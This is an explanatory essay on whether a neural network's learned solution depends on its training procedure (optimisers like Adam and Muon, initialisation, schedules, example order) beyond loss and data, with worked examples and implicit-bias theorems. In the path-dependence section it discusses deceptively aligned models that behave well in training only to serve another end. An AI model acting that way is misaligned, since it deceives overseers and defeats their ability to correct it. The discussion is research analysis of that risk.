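# Does what a neural network learns depend on how it is trained, beyond the loss function and the data?

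## The claim that loss and data decide everything, and how to test it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a computer starts with random weights, then repeats two steps many thousands of times: it measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and it adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Researchers disagree about how much the details of this process matter. Some think the examples and the measure of error determine what the trained network can do, and everything else affects only the speed and cost of training. Others think that how training reaches a low error also determines which of many possible networks it produces.

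### How training works

The loss is a single number that measures the network's error, and training is meant to lower it. A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred.

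A single step goes as follows, in the notation of *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models. The computer draws a small batch of examples and works out the loss on it. It then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, each giving how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew. An update rule, the optimiser, turns the gradient into new weights:

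θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, gₜ, sₜ; ηₜ, λ, φ)

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and s for the information the optimiser keeps from earlier steps. The learning rate η sets the step size, the weight decay λ pulls all weights towards zero, and φ covers the remaining settings. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weights. Adam rescales the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. AdamW, a standard choice for language models, is Adam with its own form of weight decay. Shampoo and Muon treat a layer's weights as a matrix and adjust them jointly.

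Someone who has chosen a loss and a set of examples must still choose the optimiser, the initial weights, the order of the examples, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule (commonly a short warm-up and then a slow decline) and when to stop. These choices make up the training procedure. A number called the random seed usually fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. The architecture, the plan of layers and connections, is separate from the training procedure and is assumed fixed except where a study varies it.

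### Betker's claim and the case against it

The best-known statement of the view that little matters beyond the loss function and the data is James Betker's short blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker wrote that nearly every model trained on the same dataset, with enough weights and training time, "converges to the same point". In the post's examples, large networks with quite different architectures produced the same images, and so did two different methods of generating an image, one that builds it piece by piece and one that removes noise from it. Betker concluded that architecture, settings and optimiser are only ways of applying computing power to approximating the dataset.

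The post contains no measurements. It reports one person's impression after watching a great many training runs. That is some evidence, but images that look alike to an observer are evidence mainly about typical outputs, not rare ones. The two conditions, enough weights and enough time, also make the claim hard to disprove, since a defender can attribute any difference between two models to one of them not having trained for long enough.

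*pretraining progress is mostly data*, a more recent essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. This result is about efficiency, so it doesn't settle Betker's claim, because it leaves open whether two recipes used on the same dataset would eventually produce the same result. The recipes also mix changes of architecture with changes of optimiser, initialisation and schedule.

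The fullest statement of the opposite thesis is a position paper, *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025). It attributes the neglect of the optimiser to intuition borrowed from convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl and every sound optimiser ends at the bottom, so only the speed differs. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and an optimiser can measure only the slope at its current position. Early in training, the weights jump between basins before they settle into a region that does look like a bowl, and a different update rule can take them into a different region.

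Pascanu and colleagues distinguish the functions an architecture can express from those that training can reach. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can in principle carry out any computation. But the gradient may vanish on the way to some of those solutions, and then gradient training will not find them, however long it runs. Pascanu and colleagues concede that expressing the model's weights differently could often achieve the same effect as a new optimiser, and that some researchers would rather let data decide than build in preferences by hand. They answer the second objection by saying that every optimiser already favours some solutions, so researchers may as well know which ones.

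This argument shows that training can reach different endpoints, but not that anyone using the models would notice. A loss surface could have a vast number of low points that all produce much the same behaviour. Betker would then be right about outputs, and Pascanu about weights. The paper's experiments with small networks bear on whether different endpoints also behave differently.

### Three versions of the claim

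Much of the disagreement comes from running together claims of different strength. The strong version is that the procedure changes nothing that matters: given a large enough network and enough time, any competent procedure arrives at the same loss and the same behaviour. To refute it one needs two sensible procedures, with the same data and architecture, and a gap between their results that does not close as training goes on. ("Sensible" has to be there, because a learning rate of zero leaves the network at its random start and proves nothing.)

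On a more cautious version of the claim, which I'll call the loss-only version, some optimisers reach a lower loss than others, but the training procedure matters only through how low the loss gets. Two models with equal loss would refute this version if they differed in a way that matters, for instance in their answers to unusual questions or in how much they forget when trained further. A difference in loss alone is consistent with it, so the test has to compare models at the same loss.

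The weakest version of the claim is only about capabilities. It holds that models with equal loss can do the same tasks, where doing a task means reaching a stated accuracy on specified inputs. A task counts against this version only if one model succeeds at it, another with equal loss fails, and the difference between them exceeds the test's noise. The two models could work quite differently inside without contradicting it. If this version is false, the two stronger versions are also false.

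### Four levels of agreement

Whether two models are "the same" depends on which properties one compares. The most obvious is in-distribution behaviour, meaning behaviour on inputs like the training data. Low loss constrains this directly.

The loss and the data constrain a network's behaviour much less out-of-distribution, on inputs unlike the training data. Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives a simple example. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape were equally correct in training, but they give opposite answers in the test. According to Hubinger, networks always sort by colour, so training can produce the same result every time even when the data don't determine it.

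Networks can also be compared by their representations, the patterns of internal activity with which they encode inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, points out that models with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations. If their outputs differ, however, their representations must differ somewhere too, unless the difference arises entirely in the final layer. The survey also warns that two models may agree on a set of test inputs only because the inputs are easy.

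The remaining level is how a model responds to further training. Developers rarely use a language model straight after pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Two models that behave alike now could diverge under the same fine-tuning. The evidence on this is recent and mixed. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that models forget less when fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pretraining. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found that Muon and AdamW changed the weights in very different patterns during later training, but neither pattern consistently led to more forgetting. The amount by which the model's output probabilities had changed was a better guide to forgetting than the pattern of weight changes.

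### Three instruments and their blind spots

The natural test of the loss-only version is a matched-loss comparison, which looks for remaining differences between models that reached the same loss on the same data by different procedures. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reported that language models with the same architecture and pretraining loss performed unequally on later tasks. The main problem with the method is that the loss is an average. If one token in a thousand belongs to an arithmetic problem, a model whose loss is a full unit higher on every such token has an overall loss only 0.001 higher, which can easily pass for a match. Matching a fast optimiser with a slow one also often requires stopping the fast one early, so the length of training differs too.

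For representations the usual score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. One cannot simply compare neuron 12 in one network with neuron 12 in the other, because the numbering is arbitrary. So CKA compares relations among examples. One feeds the same examples to both networks, records the activity of a layer in each, and asks which pairs of examples each network treats as similar. If both put the same pairs close together, the score is near 1. With the recorded activities in tables X and Y, one row per example and each column centred on zero, the common form is

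CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating all the activity, or scaling it up evenly, leaves the score unchanged.

CKA can understate or overstate how similar two networks are. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) showed that the score can be changed a great deal with almost no change in what the model does, and that outliers strongly affect it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that noise irrelevant to the task can also lower the score between otherwise identical representations. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a high score generally shows agreement only on the inputs used to compute it, and because the largest patterns of activity dominate the score, a small feature that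 determines some rare behaviour barely affects it.

Linear connectivity works on the weights themselves. Take two trained networks, mix their weights in every proportion from all of one to all of the other, and measure the loss of each mixture. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) gives the standard definition of the loss barrier, the largest value over all mixing proportions α of

L(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1−α)L(θ₂)]

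The barrier is how far the loss of a mixture of two networks rises above the average of the two networks' losses. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected and may seem to be variants of one solution.

A barrier sometimes marks a difference in behaviour. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that fine-tuned text classifiers fell into clusters with barriers between them. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one cluster relied on which words occurred and another on rules of thumb about syntax. But a barrier can also appear just because two networks order their neurons differently. Reordering the neurons of a layer, along with their connections, moves the weights a long way without changing the function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues,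 2025) undid such symmetries and then found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 language models. Even when there is a barrier on the straight line, another low-loss path may exist. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found such paths between GPT-2 models where direct mixing failed, including between a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon, whose weights have visibly different statistics. A low-loss path between two models is therefore weak evidence that they are alike.

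### Where procedure shades into loss and data

All of this assumes that one can tell the procedure apart from the loss, and weight decay makes that awkward. AdamW takes the step

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ (mₜ₊₁ / (√vₜ₊₁ + ε) + λθₜ)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v a running average of its square, and ε a tiny constant. If training settles down, the bracket has to come to zero, so λθ must equal −m/√v. An average can't be larger than the corresponding root-mean-square, so that ratio lies between −1 and 1, and every weight ends up between −1/λ and 1/λ. Zhang and colleagues build on a rigorous form of this result. For Muon the limit falls instead on how far a layer's matrix can stretch any input. One may therefore describe AdamW as an optimiser with a habit, or as a way of minimising the loss subject to a cap on the weights. The mathematics does not favour either description.

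If every effect of the training procedure counted as a hidden term in the loss, the claim that loss and data decide everything would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. To keep the claim testable, the loss has to mean the error on the examples, and weight decay has to count as part of the training procedure.

The training procedure is also hard to separate from the data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts, so changing the procedure early in training changes the examples it learns from later.

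### The path-dependence debate

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, have also asked this question. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. If path dependence is high, the circuits (working parts) that form early differ from run to run and survive to the end, so inspecting a model halfway through training is a good guide to the finished model. If it is low, similar runs produce similar models, whatever order the models learned things in, and late training often replaces early circuits.

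They suggest mechanisms for both. Early features might remove the error signal that a rival feature would have needed to grow, and training might seldom find some solutions because their parts are useless until all of them are in place. Two other considerations suggest that the course of training matters less. In sudden late transitions such as grokking, a network that has long fitted its examples by makeshift methods switches to an exact general one. Networks also have so many weights that low-loss paths may link most solutions.

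Hebbar and Hubinger took no side and said that they were grouping several properties on a hunch. The grouping is questionable because consistency between runs and persistence within a run are different properties, and a training process might have both. Later work does not fully fit either picture. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny disturbances in the first phase of training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded quickly.

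Path dependence matters for alignment because it could affect whether training produces a deceptively aligned model, the subject of Hubinger's talk. Such a model behaves well during training only as a means to some other end. It would have the same training loss as a sincerely aligned model, so something else must decide which of them appears. If path dependence is low, a stable preference for simpler solutions decides, and laboratories with similar recipes should all get the same result, good or bad. If it is high, a small change of recipe could alter a model's alignment without affecting its abilities, so a laboratory would have to copy a safe recipe exactly. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. High path dependence would also be a reason to intervene early, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models drift back under later training to tendencies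 from pretraining. However, intervening early usually means changing the early data, so the effect can't be attributed to the training procedure alone.

In the comments under Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one reader thought the question was nearly settled because training runs replicate so well. Another replied with an example of a toy network of 500 neurons. Trained without a penalty on large weights, the network drew one boundary between two classes of points. With the penalty applied for only the first hundred steps, it drew a different boundary and kept it for at least 5,000 more steps. The second reader argued that even if nearly all random starts lead to the same result, a simple deliberate intervention can still produce an outcome that would occur by chance only once in a quadrillion runs. The first reader accepted this but declined to call it path dependence, because the path makes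 no difference among those that training ordinarily takes.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model during preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. Over five seeds, going straight to the final setting of one parameter gave better logic scores than passing through a higher setting first (p = 0.032). The difference in sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was not significant. The test is small, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the training path, because the detour took twice as many steps and the parameter is part of the loss. But the second reader's point calls for this kind of test, because even if many random seeds agree, a deliberate change of procedure could still alter what the model learns.

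## What the loss and data fix, and what the optimiser chooses

The best argument for Betker's view comes from the arithmetic of the loss. Suppose that in a body of text "tea" follows a certain phrase 80% of the time and "coffee" follows it 20% of the time. If a model gives "tea" the probability q, its average loss after that phrase is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at q = 0.9 it is 0.545. The lowest possible value is 0.500, and only q = 0.8 reaches it. In general, with p for the true probabilities and the sums running over all possible next tokens,

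−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can reduce only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. In the example, the entropy is 0.500, and the model with q = 0.9 has a KL divergence of 0.044.

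The loss over a whole dataset is the average of this sum across all contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. So with unlimited data, any two models that reach the minimum give identical predictions in every context the data cover, whichever optimiser, initialisation or data order produced them. This holds as long as the network can express the right probabilities and training finds them.

Something similar holds near the minimum. By Pinsker's inequality, a model whose loss is ε above the minimum puts, on average, at most √(ε/2) of its probability on the wrong tokens. For a loss 0.01 above the minimum, that is at most about 7%.

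### Where the argument runs out

Contexts that never occur in the data have zero weight in the average, so the loss does not directly constrain the model's predictions there. The argument also weakens when training stops short of the minimum, as it always does in practice. In the tea example, a model with q = 0.9 and a model with q = 0.665 have the same loss, 0.545, because the first is overconfident and the second underconfident. Their predictions differ by more than 23 percentage points. Nobody knows the exact entropy of ordinary text, so we can't tell how much of a language model's loss is still avoidable, or how tightly Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between two models with the same loss.

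Real datasets are also finite. If the phrase occurs only once in the training text, followed by "tea", the model with the lowest training loss gives "tea" a probability of 1. That model fits the dataset perfectly but is wrong about the language. A network with enough weights can come close to this on every phrase at once, in endlessly many ways that disagree about new text. Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most solutions that fit the training examples generalise badly. Gradient training still usually finds ones that generalise well, and Vardi reports the common belief that the training algorithm is responsible. Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias because it isn't written into the loss.

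### Equal predictions and internal representations

Even two models with identical predictions might work differently inside. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for one layer the room for difference is small. Their result covers models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the list of M numbers that the network computes from the input just before its output, and g(y) is a list of M numbers belonging to the label or token y. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers all have this form.

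The proof takes two tokens, A and B, and divides the probability of one by that of the other. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

ln [p(A | x) / p(B | x)] = f(x)·(g(A) − g(B))

If two models always give the same probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same in both. M pairs of tokens whose differences g(A) − g(B) point in independent directions then give M linear equations for the M numbers in f(x). So one model's representation is the other's multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every input. Finding M such pairs requires at least M + 1 tokens. Language models easily have enough, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a representation of at most a few thousand numbers.

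The fixed matrix can change a model's representations without changing its predictions. For example, doubling the first number in every f(x) and halving the first number in every g(y) leaves all probabilities unchanged. Rotation and even scaling don't affect CKA, the similarity score from the previous section, but other linear changes like this one can, so two models with identical predictions can score below 1 on it. The theorem covers only the last layer before the output, and it assumes unlimited data and fully converged training. In experiments with finite data, Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to a linear match as the dataset and the network grew and as training went on.

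It matters whether two models' predictions are equal or only nearly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map comes close to matching their representations. In their construction, each label has a direction in the representation space, and each input lies near the direction of its correct label. The second model has the same arrangement with the labels shuffled among the directions. Lengthening all the label vectors g(y) makes both models almost certain of the correct label, so their predictions converge although the inputs' representations don't move. In a simulation, this reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation, a similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps, stayed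 at 0.001 or below.

This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because that proof depends on ratios of probabilities, and the KL divergence is barely affected by ratios between very unlikely labels. Suppose that one model, shown a cat, gives "truck" a probability of one in a million and "ship" one in a billion, and another model swaps the two. The swap adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence, but it changes the ratio of "truck" to "ship" from 1,000 to 1 into 1 to 1,000. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance that accounts for such ratios, and they prove that models close by that measure have similar representations. A corollary of their main theorem shows that if each training input has a single label, two models can both bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have representations that no linear map relates.

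They also looked for the effect in trained networks by repeatedly training an image classifier whose final representation had only two numbers. The training data was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Two of the resulting models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but arranged the classes differently. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one model, and between the automobiles and the horses in the other. The canonical correlation between the two models' representations was 0.55.

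This is weaker support for the theorem than it looks. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their predictions differed a lot, as well as their representations. The pair does show that models with nearly equal loss can differ substantially in both. The two-number representation also exaggerates the effect, since ten classes must fit in a plane and many arrangements are about equally good.

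Another of their experiments supports Betker's condition that the network have enough weights. They trained networks of 16 to 256 units per layer on an artificial task, sorting points in a plane by angle, with twenty random seeds for each width. Among the networks that reached 90% accuracy, wider ones had more similar predictions, as measured by the stricter distance, and more similar representations. The theory doesn't guarantee that this continues in large networks on real data.

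### Two weights and one example

A model with two weights is enough to show an optimiser selecting one solution among many. Given an input (x₁, x₂), the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The only training example is the input (1, 2) with the target 5, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss is zero for every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

The gradient is the error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, multiplied by the input (1, 2), so gradient descent moves the weights only along the direction (1, 2). Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and the error halves at each step. The weights always have the form (c, 2c), and the loss is zero when c + 4c = 5, so they converge to (1, 2).

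Sign descent uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. While the prediction is too low, both entries are negative, so both weights rise together. They have the form (c, c), and the loss is zero when c + 2c = 5, so they end at (5/3, 5/3). The steps must shrink towards zero, or the weights will keep jumping back and forth across the line. The steps must also add up to infinity, or the weights might never reach it. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, proved more generally that, for a single example, sign descent under these conditions ends at the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible.

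Sign descent is a common stand-in for Adam, which is harder to analyse. In this example, the substitution doesn't change the result. The second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, and that factor cancels when Adam divides by the size of each weight's recent gradients. If we ignore the tiny constant in the denominator, Adam always changes both weights by the same amount, so it too can reach zero loss only at (5/3, 5/3). Muon ends at (1, 2), like gradient descent.

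The solutions agree on the training input but not elsewhere:

| Procedure | Final weights | Prediction on (1, 2) | Prediction on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 5/3 |
| Gradient descent from (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 5 | 5 |

The last row changes only the initialisation. The starting weights (2, −1) also predict 0 on the training input, so the initial loss is the same as before. But gradient descent never changes the part of the weights that lies along (2, −1), because that direction is at right angles to the training input (1, 2).

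More training can't close these gaps, because the gradient is zero everywhere on the line. The strong version of the claim is therefore false as a general statement, and so is the loss-only version if the prediction on (2, −1) matters. A defender of Betker could reasonably reply that one example in two dimensions is very little data. Adding a second example with input (2, −1) and target 0 leaves only one solution, and gradient descent and sign descent both end there, at (1, 2). How much the optimiser matters for a real model depends on how much freedom the data leave and whether that freedom affects inputs that people will actually use.

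The same example shows how models with equal loss can respond differently to further training. Qu and colleagues prove that, in this setting, fine-tuning on a new example is equivalent to learning a correction, starting from zero, that removes the remaining error. If we use sign descent to train the first two models in the table to output 5 for (2, −1), the gradient-descent model has an error of 5 to remove, and its prediction on the original example falls from 5 to 3.33. The sign-descent model has a smaller error, and its prediction falls only to 3.89. The sign-descent model's advantage depends on the new target. If the target is 0, the gradient-descent model is already right and its prediction on the original example stays at 5, while the sign-descent model's rises to 5.56.

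### Minimum norms and maximum margins

The result for gradient descent holds for any linear regression with more weights than examples, provided some weights fit every example. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give a short proof in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. Each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions that those inputs span. Exactly one of the points they can reach fits all the examples, and it is the zero-loss solution closest to the starting point. If training starts from zero, this is the solution with the shortest weight vector, called the minimum-norm solution. The learning rate and batch size don't affect the outcome as long as the loss goes to zero, and neither does momentum if training starts from zero.

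The result for sign descent does not generalise in the same way. Gunasekar and colleagues show that when the optimiser measures the size of a step by something other than ordinary distance, it generally doesn't reach the solution that is smallest by that measure. The learning rate can then affect which solution it reaches. In one of their examples, also with a single input (1, 2), natural gradient descent (which rescales the gradient according to the current weights) reached different zero-loss solutions with different learning rates.

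Classification works differently, because the usual loss never reaches zero. If a linear model separates two classes perfectly, doubling its weights makes it more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. The boundary between the classes depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and many directions separate the training examples.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the direction with the maximum margin. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the margin of a weight vector w is the smallest value of

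yᵢ (w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖

over the training examples, where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of w. It is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The theorem requires data that a linear model can separate, a smooth loss that falls off exponentially (as the standard ones do) and a small enough learning rate. The starting point can be anything. The reason is that late in training an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially with its margin, so the examples nearest the boundary account for nearly all of the gradient. As the weights grow, the sum of those late gradients swamps whatever was there at the start.

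Convergence is extremely slow. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance from the maximum-margin direction is of order 1/ln t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that distance. The starting point may therefore still affect the result of a run of ordinary length, even though the theorem guarantees that its influence eventually disappears.

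An optimiser that treats the weights differently can maximise a different margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) found that Adam favours the max-norm margin, which divides by the largest absolute weight in w instead of by the length of w. If the only training example is (1, 2), with label +1, the ordinary margin is largest when w points along (1, 2), and the max-norm margin is largest when w points along (1, 1). These two classifiers assign the new input (2, −1.5) to opposite classes.

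The paper's experiment compared gradient descent and Adam on artificial data, and each approached the maximum of its own margin. The experimenters generated ten datasets and used the one on which the two maximum-margin directions differed most, so the result doesn't show how large the difference usually is. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues had earlier constructed a more extreme case in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017). On their separable problem, gradient descent makes no test errors, while Adam and two related optimisers misclassify nearly half the test examples. This is clearly a difference in capability, but the dataset was designed to produce it.

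### Batches, schedules and small constants

Later theorems show that the solution can depend on the batch size as well as the optimiser. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studied Adam when it processes one example at a time instead of the whole dataset at each step. On some constructed datasets, this version of Adam converges to the ordinary maximum-margin solution, as gradient descent does. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, remains biased towards the max-norm margin at any batch size.

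The learning-rate schedule matters too. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analysed Adam with a learning rate proportional to tᵅ, where t is time, for networks whose output scales as the L-th power of their weights. In simple networks, L is the number of layers. If α is below 1/L − 1, so that the learning rate falls quickly, Adam favours the max-norm margin. If α is above 1/L − 1/2, Adam does not maximise any single margin of the usual kind in deep linear networks, and the final direction depends on the initialisation. A constant learning rate (α = 0) is in this second group for any network with three or more layers.

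The cause is the running average of squared gradients that Adam divides by. Old gradients fade from this average at a fixed rate. If the learning rate stays high, the loss falls so fast that new squared gradients shrink faster than the old ones fade. Large gradients from early in training then keep a share of the average and permanently set the relative step sizes of the weights. In the proof, Gronich and Vardi use a single dataset of two examples and reach a continuous range of final directions by varying only the initial weights.

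They also trained three-layer networks on 1,024 images to tell even from odd handwritten digits, until the loss was 10⁻²⁰. The schedule whose rate fell fastest gave the largest max-norm margin, and schedules with constant or nearly constant rates gave much smaller ones. The margin is a property of the weights, and the experiment doesn't establish that the networks classified new digits differently.

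The limit Muon reaches depends on details of the code. In its idealised form, Muon replaces the gradient of a layer's weight matrix with a matrix that has the same principal directions but stretches all of them equally. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) showed that this version maximises a margin based on the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. Suppose the only training example is a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent from zero gives diagonal weights in the same 2 to 1 ratio, while idealised Muon makes them equal.

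In practice, Muon only approximates this operation. It divides the gradient by its size plus a small constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, and then applies a polynomial five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that in linear classification this version ends in the same direction as gradient descent. Once the gradient is much smaller than 10⁻⁷, the divisor is almost constant and the polynomial multiplies its input by a nearly fixed number, so the update is nearly proportional to the gradient. The remaining discrepancies add up to a finite amount while the weights grow without limit, so they don't change the final direction. Even without the constant, Muon with a fixed number of polynomial steps can end in a direction that maximises neither margin.

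Muon and gradient descent may still find different solutions in practice, because the constant has almost no effect until the gradient is tiny, and most training runs stop long before then. Adam has a similar constant, and earlier theory that included it predicted that Adam would end up with gradient descent's margin. But in the 2024 experiments Adam approached the max-norm margin even with the constant in place. Results about infinite training time prove that zero-loss solutions can differ from one optimiser to another, but they are a poor guide to which solution a run of realistic length will be near.

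### How far the theorems reach into real networks

The best results for nonlinear networks concern homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Vardi's review explains that under gradient descent with very small steps, once the loss is low enough, the weights converge to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions). This is weaker than the linear theorem, because a point that satisfies the conditions need not be even a local maximum. The margin is also a property of the weights, and Vardi notes that its implications for the function the network computes are often unclear.

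*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this kind of result to other optimisers. If the learning rate falls fast enough, Adam converges to a KKT point for the max-norm margin, and idealised Muon converges to one for a spectral margin. The proof assumes that the direction of the weights converges, which nobody has proved for these optimisers. In an experiment with two-layer networks trained on 2,048 handwritten digits, the directions did converge. Gradient descent reached the largest ordinary margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and Signum the largest max-norm margins.

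These theorems do not cover transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Transformers have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and generally make a network non-homogeneous. Vardi describes the implicit bias of such networks as poorly understood. The theory is weaker still for regression. Even for a single neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, no formula of the minimum-norm kind can predict which zero-loss solution gradient descent will reach, though that solution's weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data. Finite step sizes add further effects, such as SGD's tendency to reach flat minima.

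Some simple networks do allow exact answers, and in them the scale of the initial weights can decide the outcome. Vardi discusses a model in which each effective weight is the difference of two squares, w = u² − v². If all the u and v start at the same value, every w starts at zero. But with a very large starting value, gradient descent finds the solution with the shortest weight vector, and with a very small one it finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. With one training example, input (1, 2) and target 5, these solutions are (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). On the input (2, −1), the first predicts 0 and the second predicts −2.5. Both cases have the same architecture, data, loss and optimiser, and the network computes the same function before training.

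The theorems about minimum norms and maximum margins all assume that training fits every example and drives the loss towards zero. Language-model pretraining is usually far from this, because the model sees most of its text only once or a few times and the entropy of text keeps the loss well above zero. The entropy argument therefore applies better to pretraining, at least for common contexts, and the margin theorems apply less well. Fine-tuning repeatedly on a small set of examples until the model fits them comes closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions.

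## Proofs that the order of examples can decide what is learned

In the two-weight example, gradient descent and sign descent both reached zero loss and differed only in the weights they ended at. On some other problems, two procedures are given the same examples, and one reaches a low loss while the other makes no progress in any feasible time. The best-studied of these problems is learning the parity function.

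### A problem without partial credit

The input is a list of d coordinates, each +1 or −1. A parity function multiplies k of them, the relevant coordinates, and ignores the rest. With S for the set of relevant coordinates,

χ(x) = ∏ xᵢ, over all i in S

The answer is +1 if an even number of the relevant coordinates are −1, and −1 otherwise. The learner receives inputs with their answers, but not S, the set of relevant coordinates. With 20 relevant coordinates out of 100, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possibilities for S.

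Some algebra finds the right set quickly. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, the answer is 0 when the sum of the relevant coordinates is even and 1 when it is odd. Each example is then a linear equation in d unknowns, where the i-th unknown is 1 if coordinate i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Slightly more than d random examples almost always determine the solution, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, computes it. So for d = 100, a little over a hundred examples contain the whole answer. (This needs correct labels. If a random few per cent are wrong, a modest number of examples still determines S, but nobody knows a fast way to find it.)

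Gradient descent works by small improvements. When the inputs are uniform, meaning that every coordinate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, a nearly correct set of coordinates predicts a parity no better than a completely wrong one. For example, the product of all but one of the relevant coordinates matches the answer exactly half the time. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) point out in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that a parity of k coordinates is uncorrelated with any function of k − 1 or fewer coordinates. This implies that methods that rely on averages over examples, known to limited precision, need computation that grows like d to a power proportional to k.

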